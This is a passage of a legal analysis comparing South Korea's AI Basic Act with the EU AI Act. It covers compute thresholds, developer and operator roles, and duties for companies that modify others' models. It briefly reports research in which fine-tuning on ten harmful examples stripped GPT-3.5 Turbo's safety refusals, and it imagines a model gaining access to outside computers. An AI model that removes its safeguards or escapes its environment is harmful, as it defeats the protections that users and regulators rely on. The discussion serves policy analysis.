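Suppose A trains one model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and a hundred companies build products on it. If the law regulates the model, there is one model to assess and one set of results to submit. If it regulates each product as a separate system, all hundred products meet the compute condition, even a simple translation app, because each contains the same model.

Coverage would then depend mostly on the third condition. MSIT might decide that a chatbot with millions of users could have a broad impact and that the translation app could not. This would limit the number of covered systems and would be sensible for risks that come from a product's use, but it works badly for risks that come from the weights. If the model can give useful help with building a biological weapon, that ability is present in all hundred products. The law could still miss the model altogether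 if every product looked too small or too specialised to meet the third condition. If all hundred products did qualify, MSIT would receive a hundred assessments of the same training run.

Placing the duty on A as the AI developer would avoid most of the duplication, but it would not determine what A has to assess. A could examine the model once, or in each of the hundred products, most of which it has never seen. Article 32's list of duties does not help much, because assessing risks throughout the life cycle has to begin with training, and therefore with the model, while monitoring accidents requires information from products in use.

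The least problematic reading is probably that a system meets the compute condition if at least one model inside it reaches 10^26 FLOP by itself. B's chatbot with two smaller models would not be covered. A's model would count wherever somebody ran it, and A could assess the risks of the weights once and those of its own products separately. This reading fits the word "system" and keeps compute as a measure of models, but the text of the Act does not require it.

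### What MSIT's guidance settles

MSIT released its safety guideline on 22 January 2026, the day the Act took effect. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology adopted guidelines on AI* (2026) describes it as a reference document for operators of covered systems. The guideline explains how to determine whether a system is covered and who is responsible, how to manage reasonably foreseeable risks, and how to report incidents and submit results. It does not bind companies or courts, and MSIT may revise it. Park considers its requirements rigorous but too broad and ambiguous for companies to know how to comply.

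The September 2025 draft of the guideline covered when to assess total compute, what to include and how to calculate it. Baker Botts lists three calculation methods: theoretical estimation, empirical or statistical estimation, and hardware logs. Hardware logs record how long the chips ran, which is the information required for the formula in the first section. These methods measure training runs, so B can use them to get a figure for each of its two models, but not to determine whether to add the figures together.

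The draft Notice does not resolve the question either. Its definitions of "risk" and "safety accident", as given in the Korean version of BSA's filing, *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안에 관한 의견서* (2026), refer only to "AI" (인공지능), the Act's broadest term, which can include models as well as systems. BSA concludes that it remains unclear what the duties apply to and asks MSIT to confirm that they apply to models. For high-impact AI, BSA had asked in December 2025 that duties apply to systems, because the same technology can have both high-impact and low-impact uses. The two requests are compatible, and adopting both would bring Korea close to the EU's division between models and uses.

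The draft is more specific about which computation counts. Article 3(2) includes "any training-related computation, including data pre-processing and fine-tuning". A further clause allows computation to be excluded if it made no substantial contribution to the actual improvement of the AI's capabilities. The draft does not define "substantial contribution", although the meaning of that term can determine whether a model is above the threshold. If A spends 9 × 10^25 FLOP on pre-training, 8 × 10^24 on fine-tuning and 4 × 10^24 on preparing the data, the total is 1.02 × 10^26. If 5 × 10^24 of the pre-training went into a branch that A abandoned, A could argue for excluding it, which would reduce the total to 9.7 × 10^25.

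The Korean draft can produce a different compute total from the EU's rules. Under the draft, a developer could argue that practice examples it generated and then rejected contributed nothing substantial, whereas the European Commission generally counts them. For distillation, the Korean draft may count more compute than the EU does, because the Commission leaves out the parent model's compute. The parent contributes a great deal to the smaller model's abilities, so the exclusion clause would not remove its training compute if MSIT regards that training as "training-related" at all.

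The same counting rule affects companies that modify other developers' models, because under the draft a "substantial modification" can bring an AI within Article 32. It also affects developers that keep improving their own models, because fine-tuning after release adds to the compute total. A model that enters the Korean market at 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP could cross the threshold with a later update.

The Notice was still a draft when BSA filed its comments on 24 August 2026, seven months after Article 32 took effect. BSA asked MSIT to delay it until the review of the Act is complete, since that review may change both the compute threshold and what the duties apply to. Until the Notice is final, companies have only the non-binding guideline on how to carry out duties the Act already imposes.

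## Which Korean companies are AI business operators, and which of them carries the safety duty?

The Article 32 duties fall on "AI business operators", which include both companies that train models and companies that sell apps built on them. The article does not specify which of them must assess the risks and report accidents, but MSIT's rules and guidelines assign these duties to developers. A Korean company that only builds products on other companies' AI is therefore an AI business operator but normally has no duty under Article 32. A Korean developer would have these duties if its AI met the three conditions, but no Korean model seems to have met them by March 2026.

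### One category with two branches

Article 2(7) of the Act defines an AI business operator as a company, organisation, individual or public body that does business related to the AI industry and is an AI developer, an AI-using business operator, or both. In the English wording of Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a Korean law firm's newsletter, an AI developer is "a person who develops and provides AI", and an AI-using business operator "provides AI products or services using AI provided by an AI developer". A company that trains a model and also sells its own chatbot is both.

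The Act defines users as those who receive AI products or services, and it gives them no duties. It also recognises "affected persons", such as patients or job applicants, who may feel the effects of an AI system they never bought or operated.

Translating "AI-using business operator" as "AI deployer" can be misleading. Shin & Kim use this translation, as does CCIA, a technology trade association, in its comments on the draft decree. In EU law, a deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work, but MSIT does not normally count such an organisation as an AI business operator.

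According to Park, MSIT's guideline on high-impact AI classifies a company as an AI-using business operator if its product or service gives customers an AI function to use. The guideline excludes companies that use AI internally to develop their own products and companies that sell only AI-generated output.

*인공지능 기본법과 콘텐츠 산업* (2026), a second Shin & Kim newsletter, on the entertainment industry, names Naver and OpenAI as typical AI developers. It suggests that Wrtn Technologies, whose writing service runs on AI models, may be an AI-using business operator. A YouTuber who makes videos with OpenAI's Sora is only a user.

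The same newsletter reproduces an MSIT guideline table about software that makes film actors look younger. The company that develops the underlying technology is an AI developer, and the company that adapts it for films and sells the service is an AI-using business operator. The film studio is a user. The streaming platform that shows the film and the platform's subscribers have none of these roles.

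Individuals can be operators too, but the government excludes people who build an image generator purely as a hobby or for one-off use, according to Asia Business Daily's *Users Utilizing AI-Generated Images and Videos Are Not Subject to Regulation*.

In the medical example from the first section, company A is an AI developer because it trains a model and sells access to it. Company B is an AI-using business operator because its app lets the clinic transcribe and summarise visits. B may also become a developer if it fine-tunes A's model, depending on how much it changes the model. The clinic is a user, and its patients are affected persons.

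### What "develop" means

The decree and guidelines define "develop" broadly, as Eichen explains in the article that ZwillGen republished. The word includes creating new AI and modifying a system in ways that significantly affect its performance. It may also include commissioning AI from someone else, if the client has enough control over the design process.

Suppose a hospital group in Seoul pays a contractor to train a diagnostic model. If the group selects the data, decides the design and approves each stage, it may be the developer even though the contractor's engineers did all the programming. If the group only describes what it needs and accepts the finished product, the contractor is more likely to be the developer.

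EU law also makes some clients responsible, but under a different test. A company that has a model developed is the provider if it places the model on the market under its own name, whatever its role in the design. In Korea, a company that puts its brand on a contractor's finished model would probably lack the control that MSIT requires of a developer. It could still be an AI-using business operator if it sold the model as part of a product.

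Control over the design is also not enough to make a company an AI developer, because a developer must both develop AI and provide it. If the hospital group keeps the diagnostic model for its own doctors, it can argue that it has not provided AI to anyone.

### How MSIT divides the duties

The articles on transparency, safety and high-impact AI all impose their duties on "an AI business operator" without specifying which type. MSIT later divided the duties between the types. The following table is based on Park's comparison of the Act with MSIT's rules and guidelines.

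| Duty | Who carries it, according to MSIT |
|---|---|
| Ensuring the safety of the most heavily trained AI (Article 32) | AI developers |
| Telling users that a product runs on AI, and labelling its output (Article 31) | AI-using business operators |
| Checking whether AI is high-impact (Article 33) | AI developers |
| Managing risk, human oversight and other duties for high-impact AI (Article 34) | Both |
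| Assessing the effect of high-impact AI on fundamental rights (Article 35) | AI-using business operators |

The ministry's choice is easy to defend for Article 32, because B has as little access to A's training process in Korea as in the EU. Eichen also reads the Korean rules as binding the developer that trained the AI, unless a downstream company substantially modifies it.

The arrangement works less well for accidents. A has to monitor and respond to them, but B or the clinic will often notice them first. B has no duty under Article 32 to tell A, because MSIT assigns that article to developers alone. According to Eichen, the guidelines for high-impact AI expect AI-using business operators to collect complaints and error reports and send feedback to the developer. For an ordinary app built on a very capable model, A would have to get that information by contract.

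### The hiring example

Park illustrates MSIT's reading with a hiring tool. In his example, A develops the complete tool, not just a model, and B is a startup that resells it unchanged. Company C uses it to recruit staff, and D applies for a job at C.

| Party | Status in EU law | Status in MSIT's reading |
|---|---|---|
| A, which develops the tool | Provider | AI developer and AI-using business operator |
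| B, which resells it | Distributor | AI-using business operator |
| C, which hires with it | Deployer | User |
| D, whom the tool assesses | Affected person | Affected person |

Park's summary table lists A only as a developer, but his text treats it as both a developer and an AI-using business operator. The text is closer to MSIT's interpretation, which also counts companies that develop and supply AI products as AI-using business operators. The discrepancy doesn't matter for Article 32, since A is a developer either way.

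The two laws differ most in their treatment of C, the company that decides whom to hire. The EU requires A and C to protect D, and gives B lighter duties, such as verifying that the tool carries the CE marking (the EU's mark of conformity). On MSIT's reading, the Korean Act requires A and B to protect C, and mostly leaves out D.

The main exception for D is the impact assessment in Article 35, which must consider people's fundamental rights. But operators need only "endeavor" to carry one out under the Act, and there is no penalty for skipping it. MSIT's guidelines also recommend considering affected persons in some cases, which helps D a little, although Park finds no basis for this in the Act.

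If the hiring tool met the conditions of Article 32, only A would have the safety duty. B would still have to identify and analyse the tool's risks under Article 34 if the tool counted as high-impact AI. A's duty covers the whole life cycle of the AI, so A's assessment should include how customers like C use the tool. This reduces the gap left by excluding C from Article 32, but A would need its customers' cooperation to assess their use properly.

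### How business customers became protected users

Before MSIT published its interpretation, "AI-using business operator" was generally thought to mean roughly what the EU calls a deployer, according to Park. The definition requires an operator to act by using a developer's AI, which describes C well. The industry had also used the word this way. *AI 개발자와 이용사업자*, a 2023 Korean paper from BSA, distinguishes developers, which design and produce AI systems, from 이용사업자, which use them. The Act uses the same Korean term. This makes the earlier reading a natural one, though it does not prove what the National Assembly intended.

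On that reading, the law would have imposed duties on hospitals, banks, railways and any other company that used high-impact AI in its business. MSIT wanted to avoid burdening every industry, so its interpretation gave less weight to "using" AI and more to "providing" AI products or services. Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* similarly describes the subordinate rules as focused on minimising regulation.

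C does not sell AI to anyone, so under this interpretation it was no longer an operator. But it receives an AI product from B, and the Act defines anyone who receives an AI product as a user. Other provisions already required operators to inform and protect users, so the change released C from regulation and required A and B to protect it.

The duties that would have applied to C were still in the Act, and MSIT reassigned them to developers and resellers. Park argues that the ministry did this to avoid amending the Act. Rep. Jeonga Hwang had introduced a bill in April 2025 to postpone enforcement for three years, but it did not gain enough support in committee.

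Park also suspects that the ministry's history played a part. The MSIT division that handles AI policy grew out of a telecommunications regulator. Protecting business customers makes sense in telecommunications, where a carrier may control a network they cannot do without. A developer of hiring software seldom has that kind of power over an employer, which can protect itself by contract. This background may explain why the ministry was comfortable with the result, but its wish to spare other industries is enough to account for the decision.

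CCIA objected to the drafts in October 2025 and asked MSIT to define a user as the person who ultimately receives the AI product or service, so that companies that build AI into their own services would not count as users. It also wanted those companies to take over several duties from developers, which would suit the developers of large models. The final guidelines partly meet this request. According to Eichen, a company that integrates a model into a larger system and sells that system is an AI-using business operator. C remains a user because it uses the tool only for its own recruitment.

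### Whether a court would agree

MSIT's guidelines do not bind the courts, and Park thinks a court could reject this interpretation. He finds it hard to read "AI-using business operator" as a term for companies that develop or resell AI. The Act's purpose also supports his view, since the Act follows the EU's model, in which deployers have duties. If a court agreed, C would be an AI-using business operator and B would not.

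Park's reading also has a difficulty, because the definition requires the operator to provide an AI product or service, and C does not obviously provide either to D. C uses AI to consider D for a job. B clearly provides an AI product, although "using" is an odd word for reselling it. Each reading fits one half of the definition better than the other half, so the outcome would probably depend on how much weight a court gave to the Act's European origins.

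Park makes this argument about high-impact AI, but it would cause a problem under Article 32, which applies to AI business operators in general. If C were an operator and a court applied the article literally, C would have to assess risks throughout the life cycle of a system it had only bought. This is a reason to limit Article 32 to developers, whatever "AI-using business operator" means elsewhere in the Act. The limit would be more secure in the Act than in guidelines that MSIT can revise.

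### Duties without control

One of Park's main criticisms is that the Korean Act does not separate roles. It has a single category and leaves the rest to the ministry, while the EU AI Act gives providers, distributors and deployers different duties. Park accepts that a country may want a shorter and milder law than the EU's, but argues that even a simple law must specify who protects whom.

He is especially critical of the duties that MSIT's guideline on high-impact AI gives developers, which include monitoring the system in real time, collecting user feedback, inspecting the system regularly and training the companies that supply it to others. The guideline also recommends that developers consider the opinions of affected persons every three or six months. A developer that does not run the system itself usually has no contact with these people and cannot intervene when something goes wrong.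 If it has published its model's weights, it may not even know who is using them.

Eichen divides the duties more carefully. In his account, the developer builds the technical means for monitoring and designs an emergency stop. The AI-using business operator sets limits on how the system may be used, prepares for incidents, and must be able to pause or disable the system. This division is reasonable when the two companies work together, but it does not resolve Park's objection about open weights. In the hiring example, it also still gives B duties that C could carry out more easily.

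The decree reduces the duplication. If the developer has already taken the required measures for risk management, explanation and user protection, an AI-using business operator that has not materially changed the system can adopt them. Eichen doubts that this is a complete exemption and thinks the operator must still adjust the measures to its own setting. Human oversight and documentation remain the operator's responsibility.

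Resellers may have the most reason to complain. In the EU, a distributor mainly has to check that a system has the required marking, avoid selling systems that break the rules and cooperate with the authorities. In Korea, B has to help with risk management and human oversight, and is expected to assess the tool's effect on fundamental rights. B never meets an applicant, so Park says it would have to base that assessment on imagined uses. Many resellers are startups, and some of their customers are much larger companies.

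These criticisms apply less to Article 32. Park notes that MSIT changed little there because so few developers are involved. But Article 32 shares the basic weakness, since only the ministry's interpretation limits it to developers.

### AI that nobody provides

Practitioners were still unsure about the scope of the Act in November 2026. 김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, reported on a public seminar in Seoul where Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, discussed a lender that builds its own AI to screen loan applications. Because the lender provides customers with loans and keeps the AI in-house, it could argue that it is neither an AI developer nor an AI-using business operator.

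In that case, the lender might not have to tell applicants that an AI had assessed them. Kang pointed out that applicants need to know this to challenge the result or ask for a remedy. Kang did not claim that the Act exempts such lenders, but wanted it to be clear enough to rule out that argument. Shin & Kim's newsletter on the Act appears to take the opposite view, because its example of an operator in both branches is a company that develops generative AI and provides loan screening. The two views differ on whether a lender provides loan screening to its applicants or only a loan.

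The answer could matter more than the division between developers and AI-using business operators. If the lender buys its screening tool, the Act at least regulates the company that sold it, but if the lender builds the tool itself, the Act may regulate no one, although the applicant faces the same risk. Under EU law, the lender would be a deployer in both cases.

The argument could also apply to Article 32. A company that trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and used it only for its own research or operations could argue that it had developed AI but not provided it. If that were right, the company would not be an AI business operator and would have no safety duty. Until it offered the model to somebody else, Article 32 might not cover an accident during internal use, such as the model gaining access to outside computers.

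At the same seminar, Jeong Jun-hwa, a researcher at the National Assembly Research Service, criticised the Act for not adequately dividing responsibility between the company that develops an AI and the company that operates it. He was particularly concerned about AI agents, which may take many steps in a short time, making it hard to find where an error began. A model may also work properly when its developer supplies it and become faulty after later training or an update. Jeong called for a clear role for each company and records that let investigators reconstruct an accident, but wanted the government to study the economic and social effects of new rules before adding them.

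## When does changing someone else's model make a company responsible for it?

Both laws can transfer safety duties to a company that changes another company's model, but they measure the change differently. The EU's main test compares the computation used for the change with the computation used to train the original model. South Korea's draft Notice, the proposed binding rules for Article 32, adds the two amounts, and the modifier may become responsible if the total reaches 10^26 FLOP. A company can therefore be responsible for a modified model in one jurisdiction but not in the other.

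### The one-third rule

A recital of the AI Act mentions that companies may modify or fine-tune general-purpose models into new ones, but the Act does not specify when a company that does this becomes the modified model's provider. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines consider the company a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission compares this with EU product law, where an overhaul that changes a product's original performance, purpose or type may turn it into a new product.

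Because it is hard to judge whether a change to a model is "significant", the Commission uses compute as an indicator. A company that modifies a model normally becomes a provider if the modification took more than one third of the compute used to train the original model.

Many developers do not publish their training compute. A modifier that does not know the figure should try to estimate it, for example from the number of parameters and the amount of training data. If it can't, a fixed threshold applies:

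- If the original model has systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.
- If it does not, the threshold is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

The fixed threshold can be much stricter than the main rule. If a model was trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, a modifier that knows this figure can use up to one third of it, or 10^26 FLOP, before becoming a provider. That is thirty times as much as a modifier that doesn't know the figure can use. A developer that doesn't disclose its training compute may therefore cause customers who modify its model to take on a provider's legal duties.

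The Commission chose a relative threshold because the same change takes more computation on a larger model. The approximation of six operations per parameter per token shows what this means in practice. If the change leaves the number of parameters P the same, and D stands for the number of training tokens, then:

C(change) / C(original) = 6 × P × D(change) / (6 × P × D(original)) = D(change) / D(original)

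So for ordinary fine-tuning, the modifier has to train on more than a third as much text as the original developer did. Suppose company A trained its language model on 15 trillion tokens, and company B fine-tunes it on records of doctors' visits for its medical app. If each record is 2,000 tokens long and is used once, B would need more than 2.5 billion visits to cross the threshold, far more than its two hospitals will have. The Commission expects that few modifications currently meet the criterion and calls it primarily forward-looking, since companies may use more compute for modifications in future.

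The rule applies only to companies that are separate from the original provider and do not act on its behalf. The consultation version was less clear about this, according to *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a comparison of the two texts by the law firm Orrick. Under that version, a developer's changes to its own model could also have created a new model.

If B fine-tunes a model through A's API, B chooses the data but A keeps the weights, so it can be unclear who made the change. The Commission decides such cases individually and says that control over the weights may be an important factor. On that basis, B's fine-tuning could count as A's own development of its model, and the one-third rule would not apply. If B did the same work on downloaded weights, B would be the modifier.

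### What the modifier takes on

A company that modifies another company's model has the four ordinary duties of a model provider only for its own change. If company B fine-tunes company A's model, B would add information about the fine-tuning to the existing technical documentation and to the information for companies that build on the model. B's copyright policy and public summary of training content would cover only the data it used for fine-tuning. If B is outside the EU, it may have to appoint an authorised representative there.

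The duties are wider if the original model has systemic risk. The Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities, so the modifier must notify the Commission and carry out all the duties for models with systemic risk. The guidelines do not limit these duties to the modification. The Commission explains that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large change will affect the systemic risk, so A's earlier assessment is not a reliable basis for judging B's version.

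This reasoning seems sound, but it also suggests that A should be able to foresee the effects of smaller changes. A provider that releases open weights knows that people will fine-tune them and that some will try to remove the safeguards. Its own risk assessment should cover such changes.

### Changes below one third

The guidelines do not state who is responsible for a change below the threshold. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) infers that the original provider is. This is less certain under the Commission's definition of a model's life, which includes only development by the provider or on its behalf. The original provider clearly remains responsible for the model it supplied, but it may have no duty to document another company's changes. Fine-tuning on new data can introduce different biases and risks, as Orrick points out, so the official documentation may not match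 the model that the modifying company's customers use.

If A is responsible for B's change, A needs information that B has no duty under the Act to provide. Orrick recommends that A obtain it by contract, with terms such as prompt reports of changes, audit rights, limits on fine-tuning, and compensation if B's breach leads to a fine for A. A can impose such terms on API customers, but they are risky for open-source models. Providers of those models are exempt from some duties only if anyone can freely use, modify and redistribute the model, apart from narrow safety restrictions. A requirement to report every change might disqualify A from the exemption. Providers of models with systemic risk do not get the exemption, so they do not face this conflict.

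Orrick also suggests that B becomes the provider if it markets the modified model under its own name, whatever the size of the change. That reading would cover a large share of fine-tuned models, since companies commonly rename them. It is also hard to reconcile with the Commission's position that a modifier becomes a provider only after a significant change.

It is also unclear how the one-third threshold applies to repeated small changes. Suppose B trains A's model further every three months, each time with 10% of the original compute. No single round reaches one third, but four rounds total 40%. Orrick notes that the guidelines do not specify whether to add the rounds together, and advises modifiers to keep a running count. Adding them makes sense, since otherwise B could avoid the rule by splitting a large change into smaller ones. The answer is less clear when different companies make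 the changes. If B adds 30% and company C then adds another 30%, the added training totals 60% of the original compute, but neither B nor C has exceeded one third.

### Does the EU add the two figures together?

The one-third rule determines whether a modifier is a provider, while the 10^25 FLOP threshold determines whether a model is presumed to have systemic risk. Whether a modified model meets that threshold can depend on whether the modifier must add the original model's training compute to its own.

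Before adopting the guidelines, the European Commission (2025) consulted on a draft that covered downstream modifiers. According to *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*, a summary by the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, the draft would have allowed a modifier to acquire the duties for systemic risk even if the original model had none. This would happen if the modifier knew, or could reasonably be expected to know, that the original training and the modification together took more than 10^25 FLOP. The section on modifiers in the final guidelines contains no such sentence and discusses systemic risk only where the original model already had it.

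Other parts of the final text still support adding the figures. Under the annex on counting compute, providers that build on existing weights should include the compute used to train those weights. The Act's presumption also applies to any general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP, whether one company or several did the training. A modifier that has become a provider should therefore probably add the two figures, although the Commission could have made this much clearer.

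The same counting rule applies to merging, in which a developer combines the weights of several trained models, for example by averaging them. Merging two models trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP each gives a total of 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the threshold, even though merging takes hardly any computation.

Adding the figures has no effect if the modifier isn't a provider. Suppose A's original model took 8 × 10^24 FLOP and B's change took 2.5 × 10^24. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, but the change is only 31% of the original, so B is not a provider under the one-third rule. A's own model is below 10^25 FLOP. Possibly neither company has the duties for systemic risk, unless the Commission finds that the change was significant for some other reason or designates the model. The sentence in the draft seems meant for this kind of case.

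### "Substantial modification" in the Korean draft

The draft Notice would place the Article 32 duties on two groups, according to an August 2026 filing by the software trade association BSA that quotes parts of the draft. The first is developers of AI that meets the article's three conditions. The second, in Article 3(1)2 of the draft, is AI business operators that bring an AI within Article 32 through a "substantial modification". These operators would take on the full set of duties, which would not be limited to the risks created by their own change.

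The draft does not define "substantial modification". BSA's Korean text uses two expressions for it: 실질적 변경, which suggests a change in substance, and 상당하게 변경, which is closer to a considerable change. A short fine-tuning run that removes a model's safeguards could be a change in substance without being a large one.

Compute used for fine-tuning counts toward the total, whatever its share of the original compute. If the original model took 9.95 × 10^25 FLOP, a change of 6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 0.6%, is enough to pass 10^26. If the original took 10^25 FLOP, the modifier would have to use nine times as much compute as the original developer to reach 10^26. Whether a modifier crosses that line therefore depends heavily on how much compute the original developer used, which the modifier may not know.

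Whether the rule produces absurd results near the threshold depends on how MSIT interprets "substantial". If it adopted something like the EU's one-third test, the 0.6% change would not count. If it used the test in its existing guidance on who "develops" AI, which depends on whether a change significantly affects performance, even a modification that took little compute might count.

### Three cases

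The table shows how both sets of rules apply to three modified models, assuming that the modifier knows the original model's compute, that all the computation counts, and that the AI meets Korea's other two conditions.

| Original compute and change (FLOP) | Change as share of original | Total (FLOP) | EU | Korea, under the draft Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 10^25 and 2.5 × 10^25 | 31% | 1.05 × 10^26 | The original provider stays responsible | The modifier may carry all Article 32 duties |
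| 8 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^24 | 37.5% | 1.1 × 10^25 | The modifier becomes a provider, probably with systemic-risk duties | Nobody has Article 32 duties |
| 3 × 10^26 and 10^24 | 0.3% | 3.01 × 10^26 | The original provider stays responsible | The original developer has the duties, and the modifier probably has none |

**A large change to a model below the Korean threshold.** In the first case, the original model is well inside the EU's upper tier, and its provider has all the duties for systemic risk. The modifier would become a provider only if it used more than about 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, a third of the original model's compute. Its compute is close to that limit, and the Commission allows estimates to be off by up to 30%. If the original had taken 7.4 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 8 × 10^25, the change would exceed a third and the modifier would become a provider.

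The EU result also reverses if the modifier can neither find nor estimate the original model's training compute. A fixed threshold of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP then applies, and the modification uses more than seven times that amount. The modifier would become the provider of a model with systemic risk, with all the accompanying duties.

In Korea, the original developer has no duty under Article 32, because its model alone is below the threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The modifier contributed less than a quarter of the total compute but may have to assess the whole model. It could avoid this by showing that its change was not substantial, or that enough of the computation did not contribute substantially to the model's capabilities. Excluding slightly more than a fifth of its own computation would bring the total below the threshold.

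In the second case, the change takes more than one third as much compute as the original training, so the modifier becomes a provider under EU rules. If the Commission adds the compute for the change to the compute for the original training, the model also exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the duties for systemic risk. The original provider has only the ordinary duties.

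The modifier could argue that its model is not among the most advanced. This should be a strong argument, since Park cites an estimate of Grok 4's training compute that is about 45 times higher than this model's total. But the duties apply while the Commission considers the argument. In Korea, the same total is about a ninth of the threshold, so nobody has duties under Article 32.

**A small change to a very large model.** In the third case, the original model is above both the EU and Korean thresholds. The change uses far less than one third of the original model's compute. It is also below the fixed threshold that the EU applies when a modifier does not know the original model's compute. The modifier is therefore not a provider under the EU's compute test.

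The Korean answer is less certain. The draft's rule for modifiers covers an operator whose change brings an AI within Article 32. This AI was already covered, so read literally, the rule does not apply, and only the original developer has the duties. However, the draft also binds the developers of covered AI, and under MSIT's broad reading of "develop", the modifier could be a second developer with all the duties.

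The narrower reading seems better, because the draft would hardly need a separate rule for modifiers if every company that made a substantial change were already a developer. But the result is odd, because a company that alters one of the most capable models available may have no obligations, while the company that modifies the weaker model in the first case may have all of them.

A change of 10^24 FLOP can also be extensive, since by the same approximation as before, it is enough to train a trillion-parameter model on about 170 billion more tokens. If the modified model then caused an accident, it might be unclear who had to report it. BSA complains that the draft does not identify which company in the supply chain has the reporting duty.

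### The objection that the wrong company is responsible

BSA's main objection is that the draft would burden the company that knows least about how the AI was built. Article 32 requires an operator to manage risks throughout the life cycle, including training that the modifier took no part in. In the first case, the modifier would have to account for decisions the original developer made before the two companies had any contact. The developer could explain those decisions but would have no duty under Article 32 to do so.

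BSA wants MSIT to limit a modifier's duties to the risks of its own change. It also argues that the original developer should not automatically be responsible for risks that later modifications create, because modifiers choose their own data, techniques and uses.

The first part of the objection is strong where a duty requires information about the original training. The EU partly avoids this problem by limiting the ordinary duties to the modification. It also requires most model providers to give information to companies that build on their models, while Korea's Article 32 does not.

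BSA's remedy would leave a gap, however. If the modifier in the first case were responsible only for its own change, and the original developer remained below the threshold, nobody would have to assess the rest of the model. Assessing only the change might also miss dangerous abilities that come from combining it with the original model's abilities. For example, A could have taught the model a great deal of chemistry, while B taught it to plan long series of steps.

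There are also good reasons to make the modifier responsible for the finished model. The modifier decided to train the model further, and it can test the result and withhold it if it fails. The original developer may not know that the modified version exists. Without a rule for modifiers, a developer could stop training just below 10^26 FLOP and let another company finish, and there might be no duty on either of them.

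The change in the first case is far from routine, although BSA describes fine-tuning as a routine activity. It would take about 130,000 of the A100 chips from the earlier example a week at peak speed. A company with access to that much computing power should be able to pay for a serious safety assessment. BSA calls such a company a "deployer", but one that trains a model on this scale is closer to BSA's own definition of a developer. BSA's description fits better near the threshold, where a small company's fine-tuning could bring a very large model within the rule.

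A more workable division of duties would require the modifier to test and monitor the complete model, but not to document training it did not do. The original developer would have to provide the information the modifier needs, even if the original model was below the threshold. MSIT could narrow the modifier's duties in the Notice, but a new duty for developers whose AI is outside Article 32 would probably require amending the Act.

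The EU rules can be criticized on some of the same grounds. In the second case, the modifier may have to manage the systemic risks of a model that another company mostly trained, while that company has only the ordinary duties. The modifier does have a right to some documentation if it builds the model into its own system, unless the open-source exemption applies.

### Does compute show how much a model has changed?

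The one-third rule is based on the Commission's expectation that a modifier using this much compute will change the model significantly. The Commission cites no experiments to support the figure, and it calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

Fine-tuning that uses a small share of compute can have a large effect on safety. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng et al., 2023) reports that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on only ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, made it comply with nearly all kinds of harmful requests. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets also weakened its safeguards, though less severely, so a company like B might make its model less safe without intending to.

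The ten examples mainly stopped GPT-3.5 Turbo from refusing requests and probably added little to its capabilities. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence about risk than about capability, but the Commission's general test includes both.

Small amounts of training can improve capabilities too, especially through distillation. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 questions with worked solutions generated by a Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American school students, rose from about 27% to 50%, before the researchers gave it extra computation when answering.

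The fine-tuning in this experiment used less than a hundred-thousandth of the compute used to train the original Qwen model. That model was trained on about 18 trillion tokens, which by the usual approximation took roughly 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Even if the chips ran at full speed, the fine-tuning took no more than 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP. The researchers could have repeated it tens of thousands of times before reaching the EU's threshold of one third of the original model's training compute. The compute that Google used to train its own model does not count towards that threshold, although the worked solutions depended on it.

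The 1,000 examples may have helped Qwen use knowledge it already had, and a better mathematics score does not imply that the model improved at everything. But a gain of this size in cyberattacks or biology alone could matter.

A modification that uses a large share of the original compute can also change a model only modestly. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found in 2020 that a large model's prediction error falls roughly in proportion to the amount of training data raised to the power of −0.095. Adding a third more data would therefore reduce the error by only about 3%, if the new data resembled the old. A modifier that used a third of the original compute in this way would reach the EU's threshold with only a slightly better model. New kinds of data, or methods such as reinforcement learning, could change the model much more with the same compute.

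Compute is a better measure of a modifier's resources than of how dangerous its changes are. A company that can pay for a third of a leading model's training probably has the staff and money to test the result, while one that spends 20 cents on fine-tuning may have neither, even if it has made the model more dangerous. The one-third rule therefore spares small companies a heavy burden, but it misses some of the changes that regulators should worry about most.

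Testing the model before and after a modification would measure the change more directly. A regulator could check whether the new version refuses fewer dangerous requests than the original or is better at finding security flaws. The Commission's general test allows this, and MSIT could include it in a definition of "substantial modification". But every modifier would have to run the tests to find out whether it had any duties, and for many the tests would cost more than the fine-tuning. The Commission says it is still looking for other criteria that smaller companies could apply relatively easily.

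## Who is responsible when a European firm builds on a foreign model?

The foreign developer is usually responsible for the model, and the European firm is responsible for the product it builds on that model. The AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A firm that builds the model into a product with little or no change to the model does not take over the developer's duties. The main exception is a model that its developer has clearly kept out of the EU. On the Commission's interpretation, a European firm that uses such a model becomes its provider.

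### When is a foreign model on the EU market?

A developer places a model on the market when it first supplies it in the EU for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, even if it charges nothing. The European Commission's guidelines give examples that cover almost every way of supplying a model, including through an API, a cloud service, a software library or a public download page, or by copying the weights onto a customer's servers. Building the model into the developer's own chatbot or phone app and offering that in the EU also counts. If the developer uploads the weights to a repository that another company runs, the developer, not the repository, is the provider.

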